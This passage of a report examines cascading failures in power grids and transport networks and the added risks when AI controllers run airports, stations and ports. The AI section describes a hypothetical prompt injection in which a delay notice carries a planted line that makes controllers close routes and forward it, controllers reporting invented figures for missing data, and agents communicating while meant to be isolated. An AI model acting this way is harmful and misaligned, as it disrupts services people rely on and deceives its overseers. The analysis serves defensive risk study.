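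The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, though France lost about 7 MW of demand and one of its nuclear plants tripped. When Spain fell out of step, relays successfully disconnected the alternating-current lines across the French border. It probably also helped that excessive voltage is a local problem, so little of it reached beyond the border region, and that Spain had been exporting power, which its neighbours' much larger grid could replace.

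The direct-current link to France kept exporting electricity from Spain for more than two seconds after the other lines had opened, while the Spanish grid was collapsing. Operators had set the link to carry a fixed amount of power to help damp the earlier swings (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

Portugal had no such protection. It remained connected to Spain and collapsed with it, even though no Portuguese plant had disconnected before 12:33:18 and Portugal already required its wind and solar plants to help control the voltage.

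The Iberian grid can separate from France without a blackout. On 24 July 2021, it lost its connection to the rest of Europe for about an hour. According to ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), some customers lost power but the system suffered no major damage. In the 2025 blackout, the lines opened at much the same border, but the voltage on the Iberian side was already out of control.

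Connections with neighbours also helped to end the blackout. Spain began its recovery with power from France and Morocco. Operators tried to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations, but this failed and they had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal restarted two plants by itself and later received support through Spain. Full restoration took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

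### Overloaded lines in North America, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 spread mainly through overloaded lines. When one line trips, its power moves to the remaining lines, which may then overload and trip too. Cutting demand helps in this kind of cascade because it reduces the flow on every line that supplies the area.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), computer failures at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, began at 14:14. Three of the company's major lines failed between 15:05 and 15:57, and smaller lines in northern Ohio then began to fail too. Another major line, Sammis-Star, tripped at 16:05:57. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* identifies that trip as the turning point, after which the installed protection could hardly have stopped the cascade.

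Operators therefore had about an hour between the first of these major line failures and the uncontrolled phase. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, investigators thought that FirstEnergy might have averted the wider blackout by cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried this, but the investigators' judgement fits the way overloads spread. In Spain, however, cutting demand made matters worse.

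Once the fast phase began, the blackout spread from the Akron area across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada within seven minutes, affecting an area with about 50 million people. The grid broke into several islands after 16:10, but many of them still lost power. Parts of the United States had no electricity for four days, and the task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the country $4–10 billion.

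### The European split of 8 January 2021

Europe's grid split in two on 8 January 2021 without a major blackout. The split began at Ernestinovo, a substation in Croatia, where a connection called a busbar coupler joined two sets of lines. Large amounts of power were flowing from the warmer Balkans, where demand was low after the Orthodox Christmas holiday, to colder countries to the north and west.

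ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) describes how the coupler overloaded and tripped at 14:04:25. Its power shifted to transformers in the same substation, which also tripped, and then to neighbouring lines. One of these, in Serbia, tripped at 14:04:48.9. According to Modern Power Systems, relays then disconnected lines from the Romanian-Ukrainian border to the Adriatic, and the split was complete at 14:05:08.6, 44 seconds after the coupler tripped.

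The N-1 rule should have revealed the danger, but the Croatian operator's model treated the two sides of the substation as a single point. This left out the coupler between them, so the automatic calculations could not test its loss. Alarms had sounded during the two hours before the split, but staff relied on forecasts that showed no further overload. When the current rose again after 14:00, they discussed what to do and ran out of time.

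The split left the north-western part 5,800 MW short of power and the south-eastern part with 5,800 MW too much. In the north-west, the frequency fell to 49.74 Hz. France and Italy automatically cut off about 1,700 MW of industrial demand under contracts agreed in advance, links to the Nordic countries and Great Britain supplied up to 595 MW more, and power stations raised their output. In the south-east, the frequency rose to 50.6 Hz. Power stations there reduced their output, and an automatic scheme in Turkey disconnected 975 MW of generation.

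Both parts of the grid stabilised, and operators began rejoining them at 15:08 at Ernestinovo, using a device that checks whether two grids are in step before connecting them. ENTSO-E credits this result partly to preparations made after a similar split in 2006, including a shared system that shows operators the state of one another's grids.

The defences still had weaknesses. About 5,200 MW of generation disconnected during the split, although national rules required some of those plants to stay connected. The panel warned that a larger change in frequency could have disconnected many more.

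### What may carry over to site controllers

In Spain, relays that protected individual transformers and solar plants disconnected equipment that had been holding the voltage down. The safety limits of site controllers could interact in a similar way. Suppose station S, in the invented region, closes its platforms because they are overcrowded. Passengers leaving airport A then have to wait in its terminal until it is full, and A turns away arriving flights. Some of those flights divert to B, which soon fills up too. By protecting their own sites, the controllers have together closed most of the region.

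After the 2021 split, the panel recommended that neighbouring grid operators tell each other the settings at which their relays trip. Airport, station and port controllers could likewise share the crowd or yard levels at which they would close. They could also check whether normal peaks come too near those limits, as the voltage did in Spain.

This comparison fails on speed. When a line trips, its power shifts to other lines at once. Passengers can wait on a concourse, containers can wait in a yard, and an aircraft can stay at its departure airport, so staff may have minutes or hours to coordinate. Grid operators had that kind of time only before the fast phase began. Delay can also help in a grid, since a relay that waits a moment longer may avoid tripping on a harmless peak, whereas a late decision to close an overcrowded platform could injure people.

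Load shedding in Spain started when frequency fell, as it should, but could not correct the voltage problem behind the fall. A rule for exchanging data could fail in the same way. Suppose B and S ignore any peer whose data stops or becomes implausible, to protect themselves against corrupted messages. If A loses power and its messages stop, B and S will ignore A just as its diverted flights and delayed passengers are heading towards them.

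Engineers can find such mismatches more easily in a grid than in a transport network because they know the equations that govern voltage and can repeat a blackout in simulation with one condition changed. Every relay can also use the grid's frequency as a common sign that generation and demand are out of balance. Airports, stations and ports have no equivalent measurement, so a controller would have to infer the type of failure from several less reliable signs. Reducing traffic is the nearest equivalent to load shedding, but an airport cannot disconnect an aircraft already in the air.

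The boundary at the French border protected France in 2025 but didn't prevent the blackout in Spain. When the grid split in January 2021, both sides had enough reserves to keep running. Similarly, how well a transport site copes with being cut off depends on what it can still do without its peers. Port P, for example, could keep unloading ships without trains through S, but only until its yard was full.

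Unlike an electrical island, a site such as a port or an airport that runs alone can only keep people safe and continue part of its work. An electrical island has to balance supply and demand within seconds, but any other power station can replace a lost megawatt. A port has hours or perhaps days of storage, but it cannot replace one customer's container with another's. An isolated airport still needs somewhere to send its flights.

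Disconnecting a power line shifts its load onto other lines, which may then fail, while disconnecting a data link adds no load elsewhere unless the software reroutes the traffic. Data links are safer to disconnect in this respect. But a false message can reach every peer without weakening over distance, whereas the excessive voltage in Spain had little effect beyond the border region.

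## How much connection between sites is safe?

No known formula gives a safe number of links between sites. The mathematical models below suggest that the answer depends on what each link does. Letting one site take some of another's traffic can make both safer, up to a point, but a site becomes more fragile when it cannot work without a link. Nearly all of these results come from models, mostly of abstract networks and power grids, so applying them to site controllers is an inference.

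### Counting failures

The simplest model of a cascade, the branching model, has one parameter, λ (lambda), which is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One failed site causes λ failures on average, each of those causes λ more, and the expected total is 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ and so on. If λ is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − λ).

For λ = 0.8, the total is 1/0.2, or 5 failures including the first. For λ = 0.4, it is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Halving λ cuts the further failures from 4 to about 0.7. The total rises to 10 at λ = 0.9 and 20 at λ = 0.95, so near 1 a small error in estimating λ from past records greatly changes the predicted total. If λ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the cascade may continue until no sites are left to fail.

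The formula assumes that λ is the same for every site and at every stage, that failures spread independently and never reach the same site twice, and that there are always more sites to fail. The last assumption is false for the invented region, which has only four sites and so cannot have five failures. The formula also assumes a single initial failure. If a defective update stops airport A and port P together, the expected total with λ = 0.8 doubles to 10.

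The assumption that λ stays constant is probably the least realistic. When airport A closes and airport B takes five of its flights an hour, B has no room left, so the next nearby closure will do more harm than the first.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node needs a partner in the other network. For example, each power station in one network might need a computer in the other to control it, while each computer needs electricity from a station.

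The model has two kinds of link. Connectivity links join nodes within one network, and a node can lose several of them and keep working. A dependency link joins a node to its partner, and if the partner fails, the node fails too. A node also counts as failed if it is outside its own network's main cluster, the one large group of connected nodes.

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a 2010 review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, gives the fraction of nodes that must survive random removal for a main cluster to remain. In a single network with randomly placed links, that fraction must exceed 1/k, where k is the average number of connectivity links per node. For two paired networks of this kind, it must exceed 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network can therefore lose almost 75% of its nodes and keep a main cluster, but the pair can lose only about 39%.

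As a single network loses nodes, its main cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing, but the paired system collapses abruptly. With four links per node, about 31% of all nodes in the paired system still work at the threshold, and the slightest further damage reduces that to zero.

The equations of Buldyrev and colleagues show how this happens. Suppose 40% of the nodes fail at the start, slightly more than the pair can bear. Some survivors in the first network lose contact with its main cluster and fail. Their partners in the second network fail with them, which cuts off more nodes there, and the damage returns to the first network. Working through the equations gives these figures:

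| Round of the cascade | Nodes still working |
|---|---|
| Start | 60% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 14 | 11% |
| 15 | 0% |

If 40% of the nodes fail at the start, the cascade in a single network stops with 53% of the nodes still working, but the cascade in the paired networks does not stop. If 38% fail at the start, the paired cascade also stops, with about 37% of the nodes still working.

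The losses shrink from about nine percentage points in the second round to one and a half in the eighth, but eventually they grow again, because every round leaves both networks with fewer connections and each further loss cuts off more nodes. Staff who watched only the size of each round might mistake the shrinking losses for the end of the cascade. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (Zhou, Bashan and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which the average number of new failures per failure (λ) began below 1, stayed near 1 for a long stretch and then rose above it.

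Highly connected hubs help a single network withstand random failures. They don't protect two interdependent networks in the same way, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other that fails early. A large airport that depends on one weak supplier is in a similar position.

The thresholds themselves do not apply to a real region. They are exact only for infinitely large networks, and a region with four sites, or even 40, is too small to have a sharp threshold. The rule about the main cluster is also too strict for transport, because a port that has lost contact with most other ports can still unload the ships at its berths.

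### Backup supplies and distance

Real sites rarely depend completely on a partner. The review by Havlin and colleagues covers a version of the model in which only some nodes need a partner, as when emergency power supplies protect some of the computers. In simulations, the networks collapsed abruptly when 80% of the nodes in each needed a partner. When only 10% did, the networks shrank gradually, much as a single network does, and survived more damage.

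A node may also have several possible suppliers. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025) models this arrangement together with partial dependence. In this model, as more nodes depend on the other network, failures that pass between the networks come to dominate those that spread within each one. A second supplier or a fallback mode would make a site controller less dependent on its first supplier, provided that the alternative works when that supplier fails. A fallback mode is a reduced way of operating without the other sites and, as a last resort, without the AI.

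Distance has a less obvious effect. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (Li, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) arranges the nodes of two interdependent networks on square grids and limits how far each node can be from its partner in the other network. Its example is a seaport that needs electricity from a nearby power station, which needs fuel delivered through the port.

When each node's partner was at the same position, the two networks behaved like one and needed 59.3% of their nodes to survive. The requirement rose to 73.8% when partners could be about eight grid steps away, then fell to 68.3% when they could be anywhere. The collapse was gradual below eight steps and abrupt above that. The networks are most fragile at the intermediate range, where failures can open a hole in one area, nodes around its edge lose their partners, and the hole spreads across both networks.

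*Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes a related danger from local damage, such as that caused by a fire. Under some conditions, a damaged area above a critical size spreads through two interdependent networks until it destroys both, while a smaller one stays local. The critical size does not grow with the network, so adding distant sites would not protect against such damage.

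Gross and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could prove the theory on real infrastructure, because researchers cannot control it. They instead tested the mechanism in a laboratory, using two superconducting networks separated by a layer that conducted heat but not electricity. Each network lost its superconductivity gradually when alone, but when heat could pass between them, both lost it abruptly at the same temperature. The experiment supports the idea that mutual dependence makes a gradual change sudden, but it cannot show how often airports or ports depend on one another in this way.

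### Two networks that share a load

Connection looks more useful in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011). The paper uses a version of the sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load.

Grains fall one at a time on randomly chosen nodes. A node with three links can hold two grains. When a third arrives, the node "topples", sending one grain along each link and leaving itself empty. Its neighbours may then topple too. A small share of the grains disappears on the way, which keeps sand from building up.

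A node with k links is about equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1, so an arriving grain has a 1/k chance of toppling it. A toppling node sends out k grains, so each toppling causes about one more on average. In the branching model, this means λ is 1, and most cascades are small but a few are very large.

The researchers simulated two random networks of 2,000 nodes, each node having three links inside its own network. They then varied the probability that a node also had a link to the other network. As this probability rose from 0.0005 to 0.075, or from about one connecting link to about 150, the chance of a cascade toppling more than half of one network fell by 70%. (The paper's summary gives 0.0005 as the starting point, and its main text gives 0.001.)

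Connecting links help because they carry load away. At a connection probability of 0.075, each toppling causes an average of 0.981 further topplings in its own network and 0.019 in the other. Because most cascades are small, the second network usually absorbs the load it receives.

Beyond 0.075, the chance of a large cascade rose again. More links let load return from the other network and let that network's cascades spread across. Each new link also raises the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the whole system carries more load. Small cascades became more common with every increase in connections, even in the range where large ones became rarer.

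The largest cascades across both networks together also grew as the researchers added links. When they instead converted existing internal links into links between the networks, which left total capacity unchanged, the largest cascades hardly grew. Most of the added danger therefore came from the extra load rather than from the connection itself. Airports could create the same danger by agreeing to take each other's diverted flights and then filling the spare stands with new scheduled flights.

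Brummitt and colleagues also ran the sandpile model on maps of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States. The grids have 439 and 504 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), and eight links join them. The researchers compared this layout with versions that had no links and 16 links. More links made the largest cascades within one grid smaller, as in the sparsely connected random networks, but made the cascades that arrived from the neighbouring grid larger. The cascades were simulated, and the model does not follow the laws of electric current.

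Unequal networks are safest with different amounts of connection. When the nodes of one network had three internal links and those of the other had four, the smaller-capacity network had the fewest large cascades at a connection probability of about 0.05, and the larger one at about 0.3. If transport behaves similarly, airport B would be safest with fewer links than airport A, so no arrangement would be best for both.

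### Links that supply a need and links that share a load

The models give different results because their links have different effects. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a dependency link can spread a failure but cannot relieve an overloaded node, so the safest number of such links is zero. In the sandpile model, a link moves load to a node that may have room for it, and a toppled node returns to service.

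Some connection helps even in the first model. When each node has eight connectivity links instead of four, the fraction of nodes that must survive for the pair of networks to keep working falls from about 61% to 31%. The extra links provide alternative routes within each network, whereas each node's dependence on a partner in the other network makes the pair more fragile.

The links in the invented region can be sorted the same way, though this sorting is an inference and some links serve more than one purpose.

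| Link | What it does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted flights from A to B | Shares a load | Helps until B has taken five extra flights an hour |
| Passengers from A to station S | Gives A an outlet and puts a load on S | Helps A until S is overcrowded |
| Container trains from P through S | Supplies a need | P can wait until its yard is full |
| Electricity from one substation to A and S | Supplies a need | Backup power weakens the dependence |
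| Software from one company to A and P | Supplies a need | One defect can stop both, even if they exchange nothing |
| Data between controllers | Carries warnings and plans | Helps if each site can also work without it |

The physical links in this table do not form the loop of mutual dependence that makes paired networks collapse, because S can run trains without passengers from A, and the substation can run without either of them. But software could create such a loop. If A's controller refuses arrivals when it has no data from S, and S's controller holds its trains when it has no data from A, a brief interruption at either site would stop both. Each would then wait for the other before restarting.

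### How well do such models predict?

Both models leave out most of what happens in real infrastructure. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) tested how much this matters for power grids, using data on 40 areas of the grid covering the eastern United States and removing up to ten nodes at a time from each.

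The "connectivity loss", calculated for every test, is the average share of generators that a node could no longer reach through working lines. It depends only on the shape of the network. It was compared with the size of the blackout in a second model that included power flow, overloaded lines and cuts in demand.

The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477 across all tests and only 0.210 for random failures. A correlation of 1 would mean that one measure rose in exact proportion to the other, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% still led to very large blackouts. Power reroutes after a failure, so the next line to fail may be far away, whereas in many network models it must be adjacent to the last one.

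Which nodes looked most important also depended on how damage was measured. Attacking the nodes with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss, but attacking the nodes that carried the most power caused the largest blackouts. Removing ten of those high-power nodes blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes. A region that protected its best-connected site first might therefore not be protecting the site whose failure would do the most harm.

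This is strong evidence against using network shape alone, but Hines and colleagues compared one model with another and did not check either against actual blackouts.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) applied the same criticism to paired networks. Hines also worked on this paper, so the two papers are not fully independent. The researchers connected a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid to a communication network. A control centre used that network to measure power flows and to cut demand or generation where lines were overloaded.

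The result depended on what happened when one network failed:

- In the "Ideal" version, communication nodes kept working without grid power, and more connection always made the grid sturdier.
- In the "Intermediate" version, a communication node was more likely to fail the more demand its area had lost. More connection still helped, though less.
- In the "Vulnerable" version, generators and customers disconnected as soon as their communication node failed, and more connection made the grid more fragile.

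The communication links helped in the first two versions because they let the control centre stop a cascade, a benefit that the model of Buldyrev and colleagues leaves out. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, reports that the best amount of connection was always either none or the maximum, not an intermediate amount as in the sandpile model.

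The two sides also disagree about Italy's blackout of September 2003. Havlin and colleagues present it as a cascade that passed back and forth between power stations and communication servers. Korkali and colleagues reply that the communication failures reportedly made it harder to restore power, which would have prolonged the blackout without spreading it. They also point out that most grid control networks have their own batteries.

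The case for more connection is also incomplete, because the control centre in these simulations receives true measurements and chooses the best action available. None of the three versions includes an attacker who uses the same links to send false measurements or harmful commands. The results therefore support data links between sites that can survive losing them, but provide little evidence about links that an attacker controls.

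Recent work has not settled the dispute. The 2025 review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* describes cascade models as stylised tools for general insight. It also notes that researchers have studied cascades that start with failed links much less than those that start with failed nodes. This gap matters for containment because disconnecting a site means deliberately cutting its links.

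*Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) repeats the warning that network shape alone can mislead. It simulates power and communications with a model in which a component can work normally, at a reduced level, or not at all. Transport models need the reduced level too. In 2025, for example, Brussels Airport stayed open but did not work normally while its staff checked passengers in by hand.

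Unlike sand or electric current, aircraft and containers go where people or controllers send them, so an airport can divert a flight past a full neighbour to a more distant one. A useful estimate for a real region must include its timetables, spare stands, yard space and the rules each controller uses to close or divert traffic. The simulation of American flight delays included aircraft schedules but not the decisions of site controllers.

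## What changes when the controllers are AI systems?

In the models above, load and failures move by fixed rules. An AI controller would instead interpret the messages it receives and choose a response, which gives failures new ways to spread. Controllers built on the same AI model can make the same mistake at the same time. An instruction inside an ordinary message can pass from site to site. A controller can send plausible but wrong data. Controllers that adapt to one another can also fall into a harmful pattern even though each works as designed.

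Most of the evidence comes from experiments with language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, and with groups of agents that use them. The results were observed on tasks involving questions, documents and code, so applying them to the invented region of airports A and B, station S and port P is an inference.

### One model, one mistake

Suppose A and P buy their controllers from different suppliers, but both suppliers build on the same language model. A weather service starts reporting wind in metres per second instead of knots. Both controllers read "20" as 20 knots, although the wind is almost twice as strong. P's controller keeps its cranes working and A's keeps sending staff out to load aircraft, so both sites are in danger within the same hour without having exchanged a message. If S's controller uses the same model and is asked to check the reading, it will probably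 make the same mistake. Engineers would also have no defective update to withdraw, because the software is running as its makers intended.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a rate above chance doesn't prove that the models have a common defect.

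Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. But more accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when their makers and designs differed. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An operator may be unable to tell from the suppliers' names how different two controllers are.

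The same researchers simulated 20 employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that an AI model ranks highest. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models may be correct, since a weak applicant should rank low everywhere, but the 20 rankings were clearly far from independent.

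Forecasting is closer to a site controller's work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between their errors was 0.74–0.82, so the models tended to be wrong about the same events and in the same direction. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, which makes the exact figures uncertain.

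Different models can also fail together if they all read the same bad data. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave groups of agents questions that required facts from several documents. False information cut accuracy by 16–27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when it reached every agent, and by about 2–4 points when it reached only one. Some of this gap is expected because more agents received the error, but the result suggests that a weather feed read by all four sites needs more protection than a sensor read by one.

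### Messages that act as instructions

Conventional software reads a message as fixed fields, such as a flight number, a time and a stand. A language model reads it as text and has no dependable way to separate information from instructions.

Suppose an attacker compromises A's messaging system and adds a line to a routine delay notice, telling every recipient to treat S as closed and to pass the notice on. P's controller needs the notice for its delay figures, but it also acts on the added line, stopping its container trains and repeating the notice in its update to B. B's controller then refuses diverted flights on the grounds that their passengers would have no onward trains. S is open the whole time, and the attacker has never broken into P or B. NotPetya needed stolen passwords or a flaw in Windows to spread between Maersk's computers, whereas this attack needs only permission to send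 text, which peers already have.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a planted error spreads through groups of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. They counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, leaving out any that rejected it. In five of the six agent frameworks they tested, the notice reached every agent, even in some groups that included a reviewer. Where all the agents could message one another, this took no more than three message steps.

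The notice was a false statement rather than a command, and it started in a place the agent had good reason to trust. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens after one agent accepts an error than of how easily an outsider could get it accepted. An earlier experiment called Agent Smith provides more direct evidence. According to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), it showed that a loss of safety limits could spread from agent to agent as they met in random pairs.

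Operators may not know all the routes that messages can take. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had communicated with one another during a July test in which they were meant to be isolated.

### Data that look right

Suppose fog reduces arrivals at A from 40 flights an hour to ten, and a fault then cuts off the arrivals data that A's controller uses. Older software would probably send S an error code or nothing, and staff at S would phone the airport. A's controller instead substitutes a typical figure for the missing data and reports that 3,000 passengers an hour are on their way, when the true number is 750. S's controller reserves trains and platforms for 3,000 and turns away P's container trains to make room. P's yard fills up while the tracks at S are almost empty. A simple range check would accept every figure, because each is within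 its normal range.

Older software can also pass on bad data without warning, as the corrupted flight data at NATS showed, so AI systems differ only in degree. A language model normally produces a likely continuation of whatever it receives, so when data is missing, it may give a plausible answer and no sign of the gap.

*SoK*, a survey of AI risks to infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar chain in a hypothetical power grid example. An AI assistant draws on a corrupted source and recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like correct procedure. An operator under time pressure accepts it, which puts stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information and delay containment. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), reporting on a workshop of 30 experts in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, warn that an agent's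 confident account can make people trust it too readily. Their warning is based on judgement rather than measurement.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a wrong claim grows or fades as it passes from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent revised the earlier agents' answers. They scored the answers for unsupported or false claims on a scale from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents apparently removed some correct information along with the errors. An AI model did part of the scoring, and Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate less accurate models because the judges make some of the same mistakes. The improvement may therefore be smaller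 than it looks.

The planted notice in the experiment by Xie and colleagues spread, while the false claims in these chains faded. One likely reason is that the chains dealt with general knowledge, which a later agent could check against its training. An agent can't use its training to check whether a data source has moved or how many passengers are walking from A to S now. In that respect, messages between site controllers are more like the planted notice.

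Errors are also harder to correct late. In one test by Xie and colleagues, the error had already appeared in one round of output when they intervened at the second step, and in 3.9 rounds when they intervened at the sixth. If S has already rearranged its trains around a false passenger figure, correcting the figure does not undo the rearrangement.

Staff also have to find where an error began, because the site with the most obvious trouble may have received it from another. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a group and tried to identify it by comparing each agent's change in behaviour with the change that its inputs would explain. This identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% using only each agent's own change. In a separate test, repairing one agent chosen in this way raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the healthy group's 32%. The method needs a fault-free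 run of the same task for comparison, which a working port doesn't have, although a simulation might supply an approximate one.

### Controllers that adapt to one another

Suppose S has ten spare train slots an hour. A's controller requests some of them for passengers, and P's controller requests some for containers. Every hour, S reports the gap between the slots and the requests, and each controller changes its own requests by 80% of that gap. At first neither controller has requested any slots, so the gap is ten and each requests eight. The total is now 16, which is six too many, so each controller cuts its requests by 4.8. The total falls to 6.4, then rises to 12.2. The swings keep getting smaller until the total settles at ten.

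Now B's controller starts requesting slots under the same rule. With no requests outstanding, the three controllers ask for eight each, or 24 in all. That is 14 too many, so each controller tries to cut 11.2 and ends up at zero. S reports ten free slots again, and the three again request 24. As long as the rule stays in place, S alternates between an overloaded hour and an empty one.

If n controllers each correct a fraction g of the gap, the gap changes by a factor of 1 − ng each hour, at least until requests reach zero. The swings die out only if ng is less than 2. With g at 0.8, ng is 1.6 for two controllers and 2.4 for three. None of the three controllers is faulty, and testing any two together would not have revealed the problem.

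Controllers can also settle on a bad pattern without any swings. Suppose A and B can each either report all their free stands or hold some back. If both report everything, their flights are ten minutes late on average. If only one holds stands back, its delay falls to six minutes and the other's rises to 18. If both hold back, both delays are 14 minutes. Holding back gives an airport the shorter delay whatever the other does. Controllers that learn from their own results would therefore tend towards 14 minutes each when they could have had ten, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

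The figures in both examples are invented, so they show that such patterns are possible but not how often they would occur. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists feedback loops and destructive competition over resources among the outcomes that can arise when every agent behaves as intended, but it gives no measurements. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes invented scenarios for a smart power grid. In one, trading agents move together and destabilize the market, and in another they collude without any explicit agreement.

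Such a pattern would be hard to correct because no operator has a broken controller to repair. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach". S could change what it reports each hour, but not how strongly the controllers at A, B and P respond.

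### How the pattern of connections affects the spread

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of organising multiple agents. They tested 260 combinations of AI model, task and design. They used the agents' logs to estimate "error amplification", which measures the extra work that coordination failures cause and equals 1 for a single agent.

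| Design | How the agents connect | Error amplification | Extra text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each works alone, and a final step joins their answers unchecked | 17.2 | 58% |
| Peer-to-peer | Every agent exchanges messages with every other | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them, and some also exchange messages | 5.1 | 515% |
| Central | A coordinator directs them and checks their work | 4.4 | 285% |

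The independent agents had the highest figure even though they exchanged nothing, because nobody checked their answers before the final step combined them. Cutting the links between controllers would therefore not help much if a regional coordinator then merged their plans without checking them.

Groups of agents failed only about 1.1–1.3 times as large a share of tasks as a single agent did, so the figures above do not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had allowed for other factors.

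A coordinator can also spread its own errors. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks in which all messages pass through a central agent. An error planted in the central agent reached the whole group in both frameworks, while an error planted in an outer agent reached only 10% of the group in one and 16% in the other. The central agent evidently stopped most errors from outer agents. In the air traffic failures of 2026, a fault at the coordinator similarly affected airports across the country.

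*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that faulty agents reduced accuracy by 5.5% in a hierarchy, 10.5% in a group of equals and 23.7% in a line. Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect depended on how the agents worked together. With one of their models, giving every agent false information cut accuracy from 38% to 8% when the agents were connected in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds of feedback. Both groups were wrong most of the time even without the false information, so the results may not hold for more capable systems.

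Xie and colleagues also fitted an equation to the spread they observed. Let β (beta) be the chance that an agent passes the error to any one contact in a round, and δ (delta) the chance that an agent drops the error in a round. If every agent receives messages from k others, an error that few agents hold will spread when βk exceeds δ. The ratio βk/δ corresponds to λ in the branching model because, on average, an agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds and passes it to βk others per round.

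When all agents in a group exchanged messages, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. If the four controllers in the invented region behaved like that, k would be 3 and the ratio about 44. If an error started at A, the equation gives each of the other three controllers a 37% chance of holding it after one round, 69% after two and 87% after three.

Reducing each controller's contacts from three to one would still leave a ratio of about 15. With three contacts, β would have to fall below 1% to stop the growth, unless the controllers also became much better at dropping errors. By this estimate, checks on messages matter more than the number of links. The estimate may even overstate the benefit of sparse designs, because the fitted β was 0.92 in chains, where agents had fewer contacts. However, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* cites earlier work in which moderately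 sparse connections suppressed errors and still let useful information through.

### What AI may do better, and how far the experiments apply

AI may also help to contain failures. In Park's port example, an early forecast gives staff time to rearrange the berths. In the British air traffic failure of 8 September 2026, software that compared flight data across the control centres might have shown the scale of the problem sooner than people did. That is speculation, and a fair test would have to give AI systems and experienced staff the same disruption.

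Whether groups of agents plan better than one depends on the task. In the 260 combinations that Kim and colleagues tested, central coordination improved results by 81% on financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Recovering from a disruption probably involves both kinds of work. Agents can check stands, crews and trains separately, but each aircraft's place in the order of movements depends on the others.

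Transport staff, unlike grid operators, usually have time to coordinate, but controllers that respond to one another within seconds could remove that time. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that agents may act faster than people can review their actions.

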